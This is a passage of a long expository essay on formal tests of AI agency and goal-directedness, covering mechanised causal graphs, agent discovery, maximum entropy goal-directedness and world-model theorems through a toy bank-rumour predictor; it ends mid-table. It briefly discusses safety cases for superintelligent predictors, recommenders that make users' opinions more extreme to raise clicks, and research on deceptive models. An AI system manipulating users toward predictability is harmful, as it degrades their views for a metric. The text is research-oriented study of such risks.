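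In a forum discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, a commenter disputed the claim that the system would have no situational awareness. A powerful predictor would probably form hypotheses about itself, and errors in its model of the world could act like persistent goals even if it had no hidden aims. The later safety case allows the Predictor to model its own published answers, so it can hold even if the system is aware of itself, but it depends on harmful patterns of error being rare.

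*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* criticises an earlier mathematical bound from Bengio's group for assuming that the candidate theories include a correct one. The 2026 accuracy argument keeps this assumption. The safety theorem does not use it directly, but if no candidate is correct, the posterior could rate a dangerous Predictor as safe.

Another objection is that a predictor is easy to turn into an agent. A program could use the predictor to estimate the bank's chance of survival after each possible word, get 0.7 for "hold" and 0.2 for "fail", and print the word with the higher probability. It would then behave like a system rewarded for rescuing banks. Bengio accepts that this is possible and plans to build agents this way. He would train the part that selects actions together with the guardrail, so that this part does not learn to exploit the guardrail's errors. The published theorem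 does not apply to such an agent.

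## Finding agents by changing how the world responds

If depositors began to panic at "hold" instead of "fail", a program that picks words to save the bank would switch to "fail" once it learned of the change, while the broken printer would keep printing "hold".

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for reducing the flow of water, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

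The definition also addresses a weakness of influence diagrams, which rely on the modeller to declare which nodes are decisions and which are utilities. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure that, at least in principle, finds these nodes by experiment.

### Mechanism variables and terminal edges

A mechanised causal graph has two nodes for each variable. The object-level node stands for the variable's value on one occasion. The other node, called the mechanism variable, stands for the rule that produces this value from the variable's parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The mechanism of the bulletin is the predictor's policy, and the mechanism of the bank's fate is the way depositors react. Causal models usually assume that such rules are independent of one another. Kenton and colleagues allow arrows between mechanism variables, called mechanism edges, to represent one rule adapting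 to changes in another.

Object-level and mechanism nodes are easiest to tell apart when the same situation repeats. Rescuing one bank with a loan is an object-level intervention, which comes too late for anyone's policy to adapt. Changing how depositors react in every round is a mechanism intervention. A learner can adapt to that change, and the experimenter measures its policy after learning has settled.

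A structural mechanism intervention gives a variable a new rule that ignores all its object-level parents. For example, depositors might toss a coin instead of reading the bulletin. With such interventions, an experimenter can check whether a mechanism edge from W to V is terminal, which requires two things:

1. V's rule still responds to W's rule after W's children (the nodes its arrows point to) have stopped responding to W.
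2. V's rule no longer responds to W's rule after all of V's own children have stopped responding to V.

The first condition separates what a system values for its own sake from what it values as a means to something else. The second separates a rule that adapts because of its effects from one that adapts for another reason.

### The mouse and the cheese

In the paper's main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse earns 1 if it gets the cheese:

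Choice → Position → Cheese eaten

| Situation | Chance of cheese, going right | Chance of cheese, going left |
|---|---|---|
| Original ice and cheese | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Ice that makes the mouse slip 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cheese on the right only 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Algorithm 1 finds the edges by taking each pair of variables, holding all the others fixed, changing the first and checking whether the second responds. The mouse goes right in the original situation and left in the two where the ice or the placement of the cheese has been changed, provided it has had a chance to learn about the change. The algorithm therefore draws mechanism edges to the mouse's policy from both the ice and the placement of the cheese.

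It then checks which edges are terminal. "Cheese eaten" has no children, so its edge meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because if a machine moved the mouse to a random side regardless of what the mouse chose, the mouse would have no reason to respond to where the cheese is. This edge is therefore terminal. The edge from the ice fails the first condition, because if the mouse received cheese by lottery wherever it ended up, it would have no reason to care about slipping.

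Algorithm 2 turns the result into an influence diagram. A variable is a decision if a terminal edge enters its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal edge leaves its mechanism. All other variables are chance nodes. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal edges belong to the same agent. Here, the choice is a decision, eating the cheese is its utility, and the mouse's position is a chance node that matters only as a means to that utility.

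### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the correct diagram under five assumptions:

1. Directed paths from an agent's decisions to its utilities join them into one group, which is separate from every other agent's group and contains at least one of each.
2. After any change of mechanisms, every agent adopts the best policy for its expected utility in every situation, given what the other agents do.
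3. When several policies are equally good, the agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order.
4. Terminal edges enter only the mechanisms of decisions.
5. The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

The guarantee covers the arrows, the type of every node and which agent each decision belongs to. It assumes that some correct diagram exists and that the experimenter knows the exact result of every intervention. Under weaker conditions, the algorithms can still find decisions, but they may also mislabel other variables as decisions.

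The paper gives two cases that break the first assumption. If a human and a robot share one utility, the algorithms assign all their decisions to a single agent. If agent A's choice affects only agent B's utility, and B's choice affects A's utility, the algorithms miss A, even though A's policy can still influence A's utility by changing how B adapts.

### The bank predictor with and without its score

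Applying the method to the bank predictor during training starts with the imitation diagram, in which the score depends on the prediction and the human's word but not on the bank. The decision is the probability that the network gives to "fail", from which software draws the bulletin, and the score is the negative log loss.

The experimenter changes one rule at a time and retrains the network.

| Rule that changes | Does the prediction rule change? | Terminal edge? |
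|---|---|---|
| How often rumours are bad | No | No edge |
| How humans choose their words | Yes | No |
| How the software computes the score | Yes | Yes |
| How depositors react | No | No edge |

If humans wrote "fail" after 60% of bad rumours instead of 80%, the prediction after a bad rumour would fall to 0.6. The edge from how humans write to how the network predicts is not terminal, because if the score did not depend on the human's word or the prediction, the network would have nothing to learn from and would not respond to how humans write. Changing the scoring rule also changes the prediction. For example, doubling the weight on "fail" would raise it from 0.8 to about 0.89. The edge from the scoring rule meets the first condition because the score has no children. It meets the second because no change among scoring rules that don't depend on the prediction makes one prediction better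 than another.

A lemma in the paper lets us get the same answers from the diagram alone. A mechanism edge runs from a variable to the decision if a new parent added to that variable would still carry information about the utility once the decision and its observations were known. The human's word and the score meet this condition. The rumour doesn't, because the predictor already sees it, and neither does the bank, because it doesn't lead to the score. The edge from a utility is terminal if a directed path runs from the decision to that utility without passing through another of the agent's utilities, as the arrow from Prediction to Score does.

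The predictor and its training process together therefore count as an agent whose utility is the score. This does not mean the agent has a preference about the bank, since the prediction rule does not respond to how depositors react.

Suppose a modeller leaves the score out. The network still adapts to how humans write, so this mechanism edge remains. The human's word now has no children in the model, so the edge meets the first condition. To check the second condition, the experimenter makes depositors ignore the bulletin. The network adapts to how humans write even then, so the edge is not terminal and Algorithm 2 finds no agent.

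For the system rewarded when the bank survives, leaving out the reward instead makes the bank's fate the utility, because the edge from the depositors' rule to the system's policy is terminal. If depositors began to panic at "hold", retraining would make the system write "fail". If they ignored the bulletins altogether, it would have no incentive to respond to their failure rate.

### How the choice of variables changes the verdict

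Kenton and colleagues accept that a variable is a decision or a utility only relative to the other variables in the model. They illustrate this with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is the decision and the correctness of the reading is the utility. If the model omits the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it omits only the correctness of the reading, the blueprint is the decision and the thermometer is the utility. Each description is reasonable for someone interested only in the variables it includes.

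In the bank example, leaving out the writers can make the predictor look as if it wants the bank to survive. Suppose the human writers cared only about saving the bank and would have written "fail" every time if "hold" had caused the panics. A causal model that contains only the rumour, the prediction and the bank then has a terminal edge from the depositors' rule to the prediction rule. If the causal model also includes the word the humans wrote, the experimenter can hold the writers' habits fixed while changing the depositors' rule. The prediction rule then stays the same, because it was the writers who adapted to the depositors and the network only copied the result.

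Abel and colleagues take the paper's dependence on variables as support for their view that agency exists only relative to a frame. The bank example supports the more limited conclusion that two modellers can disagree about whether the predictor is an agent while agreeing on the outcome of every experiment they could both run.

The variables must also already be divided into object-level variables and mechanisms. In the comments under zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, Ryan Carey objects that physical systems have no such labels. He asks, for example, whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and doubts that such questions have objectively right answers. Tom Everitt, a co-author of the paper, replies that repetition supplies a natural division. An appendix shows how to get this division by drawing two rounds of a game in which the second round's policy depends on events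 in the first, removing the first round's object-level variables, and merging the matching mechanisms. This works for a learner that adapts between rounds, but as Roman Leventov points out in a LessWrong comment on *Discovering Agents*, it is less clear how to treat a system that can change its policy in response to a single event.

### Frozen networks and thermostats

Once developers freeze the network's weights, a change in how depositors react can no longer alter its prediction rule. This means no mechanism edge leads into the rule, so the frozen predictor is not an agent. Its bulletins still depend on the rumour, but that dependence is an object-level arrow, not a mechanism edge.

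Kenton and colleagues count a thermostat as an agent only together with its design process. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the existing thermostat would behave as before, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different one. Likewise, a trained reinforcement-learning policy is generally an agent only together with its training process. They present this as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

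In the forum comments, Everitt says that a spinal reflex similarly inherits its agency from evolution, and suggests the name "proper agents" for systems that are agentic in themselves, as humans are. For the safety of a deployed model, this distinction matters more than whether the model meets the definition. The frozen system that always writes "hold" to save banks does not meet it, but will still affect every bank whose depositors react as expected. It cannot find a new method when "hold" stops working.

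### A changed world described in the prompt

A frozen language model can adapt to changes described in its prompt. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, writing for the Causal Incentives Working Group, take four levels of adaptation from Dennett (evolution, experience, planning and learning from others) and place language models at the highest, learning from others. They suggest measuring how quickly and how well a system adapts, and to which changes, whereas the two algorithms return only a yes or a no.

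Suppose the prompt now includes an accurate account of how depositors react. One modeller may treat the account as an ordinary input, like the rumour. The network's rule for turning prompts into words is fixed, so there is no mechanism edge and no agent. Another modeller may define the policy as the network's rule for turning rumours into words when the account is in the prompt. The depositors' behaviour then changes the policy, and the mechanism edge returns. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses a wording of the definition that suits the second reading, because it refers to what a system would do if it were aware that its decisions had different effects.

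Whether the restored edge is terminal depends on how the network uses the prompt's account of the depositors. One network might copy the archive regardless of that account, another might write whichever word is more likely to come true, and a third might try to keep the bank open.

| Account of depositors in the prompt | Copier | Forecaster | Rescuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank fails 80% of the time after "fail", 30% after "hold" | Human rates | "fail" | "hold" |
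| Bank fails 30% of the time after "fail", 80% after "hold" | Human rates | "fail" | "fail" |
| Bank fails 90% of the time after either word | Human rates | "fail" | Usual word |
| Bank fails 10% of the time after either word | Human rates | "hold" | Usual word |

The copier never adapts. The forecaster adapts even when its word has no effect on the bank, so its edge fails the second condition. The rescuer adapts only when its word affects the bank, so its edge is terminal and the bank's fate is its utility.

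An experimenter could put these four accounts into a real model's prompt without retraining it. Even if the model answered as a rescuer would, its answers would not show where the aim came from. If the prompt also told the model to write as an official determined to calm depositors, the aim might belong to that character and not to the network. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes the same argument about deception experiments. An objective supplied from outside is enough to explain the behaviour, so it does not establish that the model has an objective of its own.

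### Adapting without steering

Kenton and colleagues propose adaptation as a test for goal-directed influence, arguing that only a system that would adapt can be trying to influence something systematically. This makes adaptation necessary for steering, but not sufficient. The predictor responds to human writing habits even though its predictions have no effect on the archive.

The case is harder when the forecast affects the outcome. With the original depositors, the retrained forecaster settles on the honest forecast of 0.6, while the loss-minimiser publishes 1. With the calmer depositors, whose failure rate is 0.2 + 0.5p, the retrained forecaster publishes 0.4 and the loss-minimiser publishes 0. Both adapt to a change in how their forecasts affect the bank, but only the loss-minimiser exploits that effect.

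The algorithms don't separate these two systems. If the model includes the score, each forecast is a decision whose utility is the score, and the diagram has a path from the forecast through the bank to the score. If the model leaves the score out, the experimenter has to make depositors ignore the forecast. Both systems then forecast whatever the failure rate is and respond when it changes, so the edge fails the second condition and the algorithms find no agent in either system. The paper suggests that the algorithms will detect a decision if the model includes some variable on the path to the utility. The bank is such a variable, but they miss the decision because the forecast also affects the score directly.

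Retraining also breaks the second assumption, because 0.6 is not the forecast with the lowest expected loss. Telling the two systems apart requires comparing their actual forecasts with the honest one, and the node types don't contain that information.

### The recommender and the actor-critic

The method also exposed a problem with incentive analysis. Recommender systems can raise their click rates by making users' opinions more extreme and so more predictable. Everitt and colleagues (2021) had proposed rewarding a recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In their diagram, recommendations change the user's later opinions, but those opinions do not affect the reward. By the path criterion, the recommender therefore has no control incentive on them.

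Kenton and colleagues ask where the model of the user came from. Developers commonly fit such models to records of past clicks. If users had reacted differently to recommendations, the records would be different, so the predicted clicks and the recommender's policy would be too:

How users react → How the reward is computed → Recommender's policy

This path consists only of mechanisms, so the original diagram cannot show it. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender may be influencing users in a goal-directed way after all. They add that Everitt and colleagues probably had in mind a different way of computing predicted clicks that would not create this path. Leventov disputes the arrows in the new graph but agrees that a fixed formula for clicks would remove the link.

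An equivalent case arises in the bank example if software rewards each bulletin with the survival rate recorded after past bulletins with the same word, which is 0.7 for "hold" and 0.2 for "fail". No path runs from the bulletin through today's bank to the reward, so there is no control incentive on the bank. But the system always writes "hold", just as the system rewarded for actual survival does. It would also have learned to write "fail" if past depositors had panicked at "hold".

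The second case came from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who used it to question the reliability of incentive diagrams. In actor-critic reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward that each action would bring, and an actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The action changes the state of the world, which determines the reward. The critic's utility depends on how closely its estimate matches that reward. A modeller might reasonably treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as a mechanism. Under the path criterion, the resulting diagram has no control incentive on the state or the reward, although the whole system is plainly trying to influence both.

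Algorithms 1 and 2 find two agents, a critic and an actor. The critic adapts to how actions change the world, while the actor adapts to the critic and responds to the world only through it. The single-agent criterion does not apply to a diagram with two agents, and Kenton and colleagues leave a multi-agent one to future work. They show that merging the two components into one decision-maker restores the expected control incentives on the state and the reward. Leventov also prefers to model this as a single agent, with the critic's estimates as part of the mechanism behind the action.

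Kenton and colleagues conclude from the recommender example that an incentive diagram can be trusted only if no mechanism edge enters the mechanism of a non-decision variable.

### A corpus shaped by earlier models

In pretraining diagrams, the next word in the corpus is a chance node. The condition holds only if the rule that produced that word does not depend on any other rule in the model. Kenton and colleagues note that data from processes that include agents often violate this kind of independence, and give sociological data and the output of reinforcement-learning agents as likely examples. Human-written text already has this problem if the writers chose their words with the effects in mind.

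Suppose developers rewarded an earlier model for keeping banks open, and its bulletins then entered the corpus for a successor. The rule behind the corpus now depends on how depositors reacted:

How depositors react → Earlier model's policy → Successor's policy

The corpus does not meet the condition. The successor still has no control incentive on the bank during training, but it learns to write "hold", and it would have learned to write "fail" if "hold" had caused the panics. The diagram correctly describes the successor's training signal but does not show the reason for its behaviour.

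Even if the earlier model had only copied human rates that did not depend on depositors, the corpus would still break the condition, because an edge would run from the humans' habits to the earlier model's policy. That edge would not matter for the question about the bank. Marking the earlier model's word as a decision can repair the diagram, but this requires an incentive criterion for two agents.

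The result also depends on when depositors' habits change. A change made after the corpus is complete cannot reach the successor through the corpus, so an experimenter who could change only future depositors' habits would find no edge. An experimenter who could also change past depositors' habits would find the path described above.

In practice, nobody could run all these experiments on a large model. zac_kenton estimates that the number of steps grows with the square of the number of variables, but this seems to count only the pairs of variables. For each pair, the algorithm as written also tests many settings of all the other variables, and many of these tests would require retraining the network. Everitt replies to such concerns that the work's main value is conceptual, because a claim about agency has a definite meaning if an experiment could test it in principle.

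### Why adaptation requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study systems that adapt to changes without retraining. Suppose a system receives a description of which variables have changed and how, and responds with an optimal policy each time. They prove that, for almost all decision tasks of a certain type, its policies under a large enough set of changes determine the full causal model of the variables that affect its utility. If the policies are only nearly optimal, they determine an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall in utility when that shortfall is small.

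The proof uses the points at which the system switches from one answer to another. Suppose a system earns 1 for matching the human's word and has seen a good rumour, after which humans write "fail" 20% of the time. A censor replaces the human's word with "fail" with probability m, and the system knows m. The word is then "fail" with probability m + 0.2(1 − m), which reaches one half at m = 0.375. An observer who saw the system switch from "hold" to "fail" at that point could calculate the 20% rate without seeing a human's word.

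The theorem covers tasks in which the decision does not affect any of the variables that determine the utility, such as matching a human's word. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to tasks in which the decision does affect those variables, such as rescuing the bank.

A system can have a causal model of the world without being an agent that adapts to pursue something in it. Richens and Everitt prove that a causal model is enough to work out an optimal policy for any given utility, but the utility has to come from somewhere else. Someone who wants the bank to survive can use a model of the depositors to choose "hold", someone who wants it to collapse can use the same model to choose "fail", and a forecaster can use it to get the probability of either outcome. A system may also have this information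 without using it to choose its outputs.

A text predictor may well have such a model. Richens and Everitt cite a network that was trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello and formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match. A similar finding about banks would show that the predictor had the knowledge needed to steer them, but not whether it preferred any outcome.

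Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result about systems that can pursue many different goals, each a sequence of up to n steps. Let P be the probability that an action leads to a particular next state, and let δ limit how far the system's success rate falls short of the best possible. An observer can recover P from the system's choices with an error of at most

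√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.8, n = 101 and δ = 0, this is about 0.06. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to systems that see only part of their environment or choose partly at random. Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the system uses it to plan. They also prove that the choices of a system that is optimal only for goals about the next state reveal nothing about these probabilities. A text predictor, by contrast, outputs probabilities directly, so an observer can see what it has learned without giving it a goal.

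## Goal-directedness as fit to a utility function

Agent discovery needs experiments that change how the world works. A less demanding test measures how well one can predict a system's existing behaviour by assuming that the system pursues a goal.

The idea comes from Dennett's intentional stance. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) argues that any system whose behaviour this stance predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. On this view, belief is objective, but an observer can detect it only by adopting the stance and checking how well it works. Besides the physical and intentional stances, Dennett describes a design stance, which assumes that a system will work as its designers intended. Most people use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring.

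The design stance already predicts the bank predictor's bulletins perfectly, because the network reproduces the rates in the archive. Attributing a goal to the network might predict the bulletins just as well, so it matters whether a measure of goal-directedness compares the goal with a rival description or only with random behaviour.

### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two rival descriptions. A device is a direct rule from inputs to outputs. An agent is a goal together with a procedure that picks the best action for it, apart from mistakes at some unknown rate. The observer gives each kind of description a prior probability of one half. Bayes' rule then gives

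P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D),

where A is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over all the goals under consideration, and D is the same average over devices.

In experiments by Orseau and colleagues, a triangle moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle can react only to the cell in front of it and its own last move. Under the agent description, it heads for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times as likely under the agent description as under the device description. The method still classified it as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. It classified running in circles and following walls as device behaviour, and gave random movement a 92% probability of coming from a device. On one path, the triangle approached one balloon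 and then went to another, and the agent description was more likely only when the researchers allowed goals to change along the way.

The set of possible goals matters just as much for the bank. Suppose the predictor writes 50 bulletins after bad rumours and 50 after good ones, matching the human rates exactly. A device has one unknown probability of "fail" for each kind of rumour. If the only possible goals are that the bank fails and that it survives, the probability that the predictor is an agent is about 3 in 100 million. If the possible goals also include failure after bad rumours with survival after good ones, and the reverse, the probability rises to 72%. The agent description is then more probable because it has only one unknown error rate to fit, whereas the device has two unknown probabilities.

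Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, when a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, naming a goal cannot describe its behaviour more briefly than stating the choice does. Second, the method considers only the system's actual behaviour, so the pipe-blocking rock could pass for an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further and questions whether an observer can, even in principle, tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour.

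### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how goal-directed a system is, rather than classifying it as goal-directed or not. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a utility function than by assuming that it acts at random. The comparison does not include a competing model of the system as a device.

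The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose the variables that count as decisions, and a candidate utility function U.
2. For each expected utility that some policy can attain, find the policy that attains it with the highest entropy, meaning the most random one. This gives a prediction for every level of competence and assumes nothing else about the system.
3. Take the policy from step 2 that best predicts the system's behaviour, and measure how much better it does than a uniformly random choice.
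4. If the utility function is unknown, repeat this for every function in a chosen class and keep the highest score.

For a single decision d made after an observation s, the policies in step 2 have a form known as a Boltzmann policy:

π(d | s) = exp(β E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β E[U | d′, s]),

where the sum runs over all options d′. The rationality parameter β is zero for random choice and grows as the policy approaches the best one. It is negative for a policy that works against U. With n options,

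MEG = max over β of E[log π(d | s)] + log n,

where the average follows the system's actual behaviour. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right with equal probability and moves either towards it or away. The utility is +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. At β = log 2, moving towards the cheese has a weight of 2 and moving away has a weight of 1/2, so the Boltzmann policy also moves towards it with probability 0.8. The average log probability this policy assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50, against −0.69 for random choice, so MEG is 0.19 nats. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, the best β is infinite and MEG is 0.69 nats, the highest value possible with two options.

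Suppose an observer knows only that the mouse may care about the cheese. The class in step 4 then contains every utility function of the target variable, which is whether the mouse gets the cheese. These functions differ meaningfully only in whether the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or is indifferent, and the score is still 0.19.

### Scores for the bank predictor

The bank predictor's score depends on which variables its supposed utility function may include. In the table, the utility is +1 for a favoured outcome and −1 otherwise.

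| Target variables | Best-fitting preference | Boltzmann probability of "fail" after a bad / good rumour | β | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's fate | None | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Rumour and bank's fate | Failure after bad rumours, survival after good ones | 0.8 / 0.2 | 1.39 | 0.19 |
| Rumour and bulletin | "Fail" after bad rumours, "hold" after good ones | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.19 |

If utility depends only on the bank's fate, each word has the same expected utility whatever the rumour, so any Boltzmann policy must write "fail" with the same probability p in both cases. Half of all bulletins are "fail", so the average log probability is ½ log p + ½ log(1 − p), which is highest at p = ½. Therefore, no fixed preference about the bank predicts the bulletins better than a coin toss.

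When the utility may also depend on the rumour, the expected utility after a bad rumour is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for "fail" and 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 for "hold". After a good rumour, it is 0.4 for "hold" and −0.6 for "fail". The gap is 1 in both cases, so β = log 4 makes the preferred word four times as likely as the other, which reproduces the predictor's behaviour exactly. With the rumour and the bulletin as targets, the gap is 2, so half that β gives the same policy.

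Adding the rumour to the target variables is legitimate. MacDermott and colleagues point out that some agents take an instruction as part of their input, and that one can see how goal-directed these agents are only by including the instruction among the targets. A rumour could play the same role for a system ordered to ruin banks that have a bad reputation.

Imitation and conditional preference look alike here because there are only two words, so the policy is one probability for each rumour. A utility function that depends on the rumour can set a separate direction and strength of preference for each, and can therefore match any pair of probabilities. The resulting score is 0.28 bits, which is the 1 bit of uncertainty in a random word minus the predictor's training loss of 0.72 bits. The score measures how predictable the word is once the rumour is known, so a model that faithfully copies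 a predictable human also gets a positive score.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score may also change if a variable has many fine-grained values instead of two. Suppose the decision in the bank example is the probability that the network gives to "fail", with 99 possible values from 0.01 to 0.99. If the utility is the negative log loss against the human's word, the predictor always chooses the best value, so MEG is log 99, or 4.60 nats. If the targets are instead the rumour and the bank's fate, MEG is at most 0.63 nats. A preference about the bank makes expected utility linear in the probability, so a Boltzmann policy favours 0.99 and 0.01 over the predictor's actual 0.8 and 0.2. The network's probabilities therefore give an observer strong evidence for imitation over this kind of preference, which the words alone do not provide.

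### Properties of the measure

MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG stays the same if one multiplies the utility function by any nonzero number or adds a constant to it, because β adjusts to compensate. If β were fixed at 1, doubling the utility would change the average log probability for the perfect mouse from −0.13 to −0.018 without changing its preferences. The multiplier can be negative, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds this odd could give such behaviour a negative score.

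MEG ranges from zero to the sum of log n over all decisions. A uniformly random policy scores zero, and a uniquely best or uniquely worst policy scores the maximum. Scores add up over decisions, so 1,000 bulletins from the bank predictor would score 193 nats with the rumours and the banks' fates as targets, but this larger score reflects more evidence rather than a stronger preference.

The score is also zero for any target that the decision cannot affect, such as the human's word, but the slightest influence is enough to make it positive. If "fail" raised the bank's chance of failing only from 50% to 51%, the predictor would still score 0.19 with the rumour and the bank's fate as targets, though β would be about 69 instead of 1.39. The score therefore doesn't measure how much power a system has over its target.

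MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. If a decision carries no information about a distant variable T once we know a nearer variable S, then MEG for S is at least as high as MEG for T. In the proof, they give each value of S the average utility of the values of T that follow it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so any prediction made from a utility function over T can also be made from one over S. An observer who suspects long-term aims can therefore look for evidence close to the decision. Suppose a regional recession depends on the rumour and the bulletin only through the bank's fate. The predictor's MEG for the bank's fate is zero, so its MEG for the recession is zero too.

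### Results in CliffWorld

When a system makes a series of decisions, the algorithm works backwards from the last one to find the Boltzmann policy for a given β. It then raises β if the real policy has a higher expected utility than the Boltzmann policy, and lowers it otherwise, until the two expected utilities are equal. If the utility function is unknown, the algorithm also adjusts a neural network that represents it. This search can stop too early, so it yields only a lower bound on MEG.

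MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping onto the cliff along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind also pushes it up one square. The reward is +10 on a goal square, −10 on the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

| Policy | MEG for the environment's reward | MEG for an unknown utility over squares |
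|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| 10% random actions | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% random actions | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50% random actions | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% random actions | 0.008 | 0.091 |

As the goal region grows, more policies do well, so success is weaker evidence that a policy aims at it. The paper reports that the score for the environment's reward falls as the task gets easier, although it rises slightly from three to four goal squares. The score for an unknown utility stays high. This is because the optimal policy always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a utility function that rewards only those squares predicts this well. With one goal square, the unknown-utility score is lower than the true-reward score, perhaps because the search stopped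 too early.

Adding 10% random actions reduced the score for the environment's reward to 2.4, probably because a Boltzmann policy rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, such as stepping off the cliff, whereas random actions include both these and harmless mistakes. MEG for a known utility thus depends on the kind of mistakes a system makes as well as the number.

### Limits of the measure

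MEG avoids the triviality problem only if the target variables exclude the system's own behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues warn that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score when the target variables are its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. For example, a model that always gives the same 100-token reply, from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would score 1,082 nats regardless of the reply's content. Conversely, the score can be misleadingly low if the target variables omit the one the system pursues.

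The score also depends on the situations in which one observes the system. The score of zero for the bank's fate depends on good and bad rumours being equally common. If 90% of rumours were bad, 74% of the predictor's bulletins would be "fail", and MEG for the bank's fate alone would rise to 0.12. The best-fitting utility function would assign failure the higher utility, even though the network still responded to each rumour in the same way. In longer tasks the effect can be much larger. MacDermott and colleagues note that two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first steps lead them into different parts of the environment.

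To apply the algorithms, a researcher must be able to run other policies in the same environment, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. For the bank, that means sending bulletins to real or simulated depositors. The calculation may also be intractable when there are very many possible states, and the paper tests it only in small environments. Studies of real models also start with small environments. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, places a language model in a grid.

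Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that a score like MEG measures only the fit between a formal model and a system. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a grid with no cheese. Every policy is then equally good at getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it and a mouse wandering at random both score zero. A system that wanted to save the bank would also score zero if depositors ignored the bulletins. This is a serious problem if a score of zero is supposed to mean that a system has no goal, but not if it means, as MacDermott and colleagues interpret it, that the system's behaviour gives no evidence of one.

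Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about granularity is harder to answer. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and many such goals predict the same movements. The bank example has the same problem, since the verdict changes if candidate goals are allowed to refer to the rumour. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that the method treats one agent at a time, and that the calculation can become intractable when two agents anticipate each other. *The Veto Variable* (2026) defends the measure because it makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to stated candidate goals, which implies that a score has no meaning until those goals are specified.

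### MEG compared with agent discovery

MacDermott and colleagues present MEG as an improvement on *Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues. They mainly criticize the earlier method for relying on labels without giving a rule for assigning them. The mouse example can be drawn with three ordinary variables (the cheese's position, the mouse's movement and whether it gets the cheese) or with a mechanism variable added for each. Kenton and colleagues' algorithms find an agent only in the second diagram. MacDermott and colleagues regard the two diagrams as essentially the same causal model, and MEG has the same value for both.

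*Measuring Goal-Directedness* lists further advantages of MEG. The model does not need to contain a utility variable already, because MEG treats the utility as a hypothesis that the observer adds. MEG also measures the degree of goal-directedness, whereas the earlier method gives only a yes or no. A computer can calculate MEG for small worlds.

The criticism about labels has some merit, but the simpler diagram leaves out how the mouse's policy adapts, which the mechanism variables record in the other diagram. MEG also requires an arbitrary choice of target variables, and the bank predictor scores 0 or 0.19 depending on that choice.

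MEG cannot distinguish between systems that show the same behavior, a case that agent discovery handles well. The broken printer and a system that wants to save the bank produce the same bulletins, so MEG gives both a score of 0.69 with respect to the bank's fate. MacDermott and colleagues call this kind of limitation the main drawback of their measure and suggest applying it to data from interventions, which they leave to future work.

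The bank example shows how that could help. Suppose half the observations come from the original depositors and half from depositors who panic at "hold" instead of "fail". Each system knows which kind of depositor it faces, and a single utility function with a single value of β has to predict what it says to both. The target variables are the rumour and the bank's fate.

| System | MEG with the original depositors | MEG per bulletin with both kinds |
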